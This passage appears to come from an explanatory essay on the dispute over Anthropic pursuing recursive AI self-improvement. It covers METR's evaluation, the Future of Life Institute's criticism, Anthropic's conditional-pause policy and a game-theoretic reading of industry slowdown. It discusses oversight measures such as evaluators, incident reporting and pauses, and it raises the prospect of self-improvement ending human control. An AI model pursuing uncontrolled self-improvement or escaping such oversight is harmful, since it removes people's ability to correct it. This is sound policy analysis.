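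They did not claim this was certain. Limited computing power, diminishing returns, slow training runs or tasks that resist automation could prevent it. But they argued that governments should prepare beforehand, because an explosion would leave little time to act once it had begun. They asked for more government insight into automated research, mandatory reporting of incidents, independent evaluators and ways to pause some kinds of AI work. These proposals would be useful even if an explosion never happened, so they are easier to defend than a prediction of when one will happen.

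In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down voluntarily and written that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". METR's researchers, who were inside Anthropic at the time, found that the company was speeding up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

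The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, regards this as hypocrisy. Its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised a statement signed by the psychologist Steven Pinker and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, among others. The signatories wanted to curb Anthropic's political influence and reject what they called its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused the company of warning the public about extinction while telling investors that self-improvement was its competitive advantage. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wrote that Anthropic should stop immediately and press for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

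The institute also pointed out that Anthropic had abandoned an earlier promise to pause unsafe development. This criticism is stronger than the charge of hypocrisy. A company can sincerely believe that everyone should slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, but people have less reason to trust its safety commitments if it drops them when they become hard to keep. Aguirre's claim that most experts expect autonomous self-improvement to end human control is weaker, because the institute offers no survey to support it.

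In June, Anthropic had set out its case for continuing. According to Tom's Hardware, it said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that if it stopped alone, another company would take the lead and nothing would change more broadly. Zinner quotes a similar position from Anthropic's policy, in which the company recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". After METR's report, McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace and further steps on safety and security.

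In Conitzer's game, Anthropic's argument holds if the damage doesn't add up across companies, because a company that holds back then loses the benefits and protects nobody. If the damage does add up and r is above 1, the argument fails, because starting hurts the company more than it helps, whatever its rivals do. In either case, Aguirre's proposal makes sense if one company's example would help bring about a law that binds the rest. Nobody can be sure that it would, and Anthropic might have less influence over such a law if it fell behind.

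Both sides say they would like everyone to slow down together, which would require each company to be able to check on the others. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff access much like an employee's. But as Mother Jones notes, companies still decide how much evaluators may see, and critics doubt that METR can be an effective check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic's rivals would also want evidence they could examine themselves, and the redactions in METR's report removed most of that evidence.
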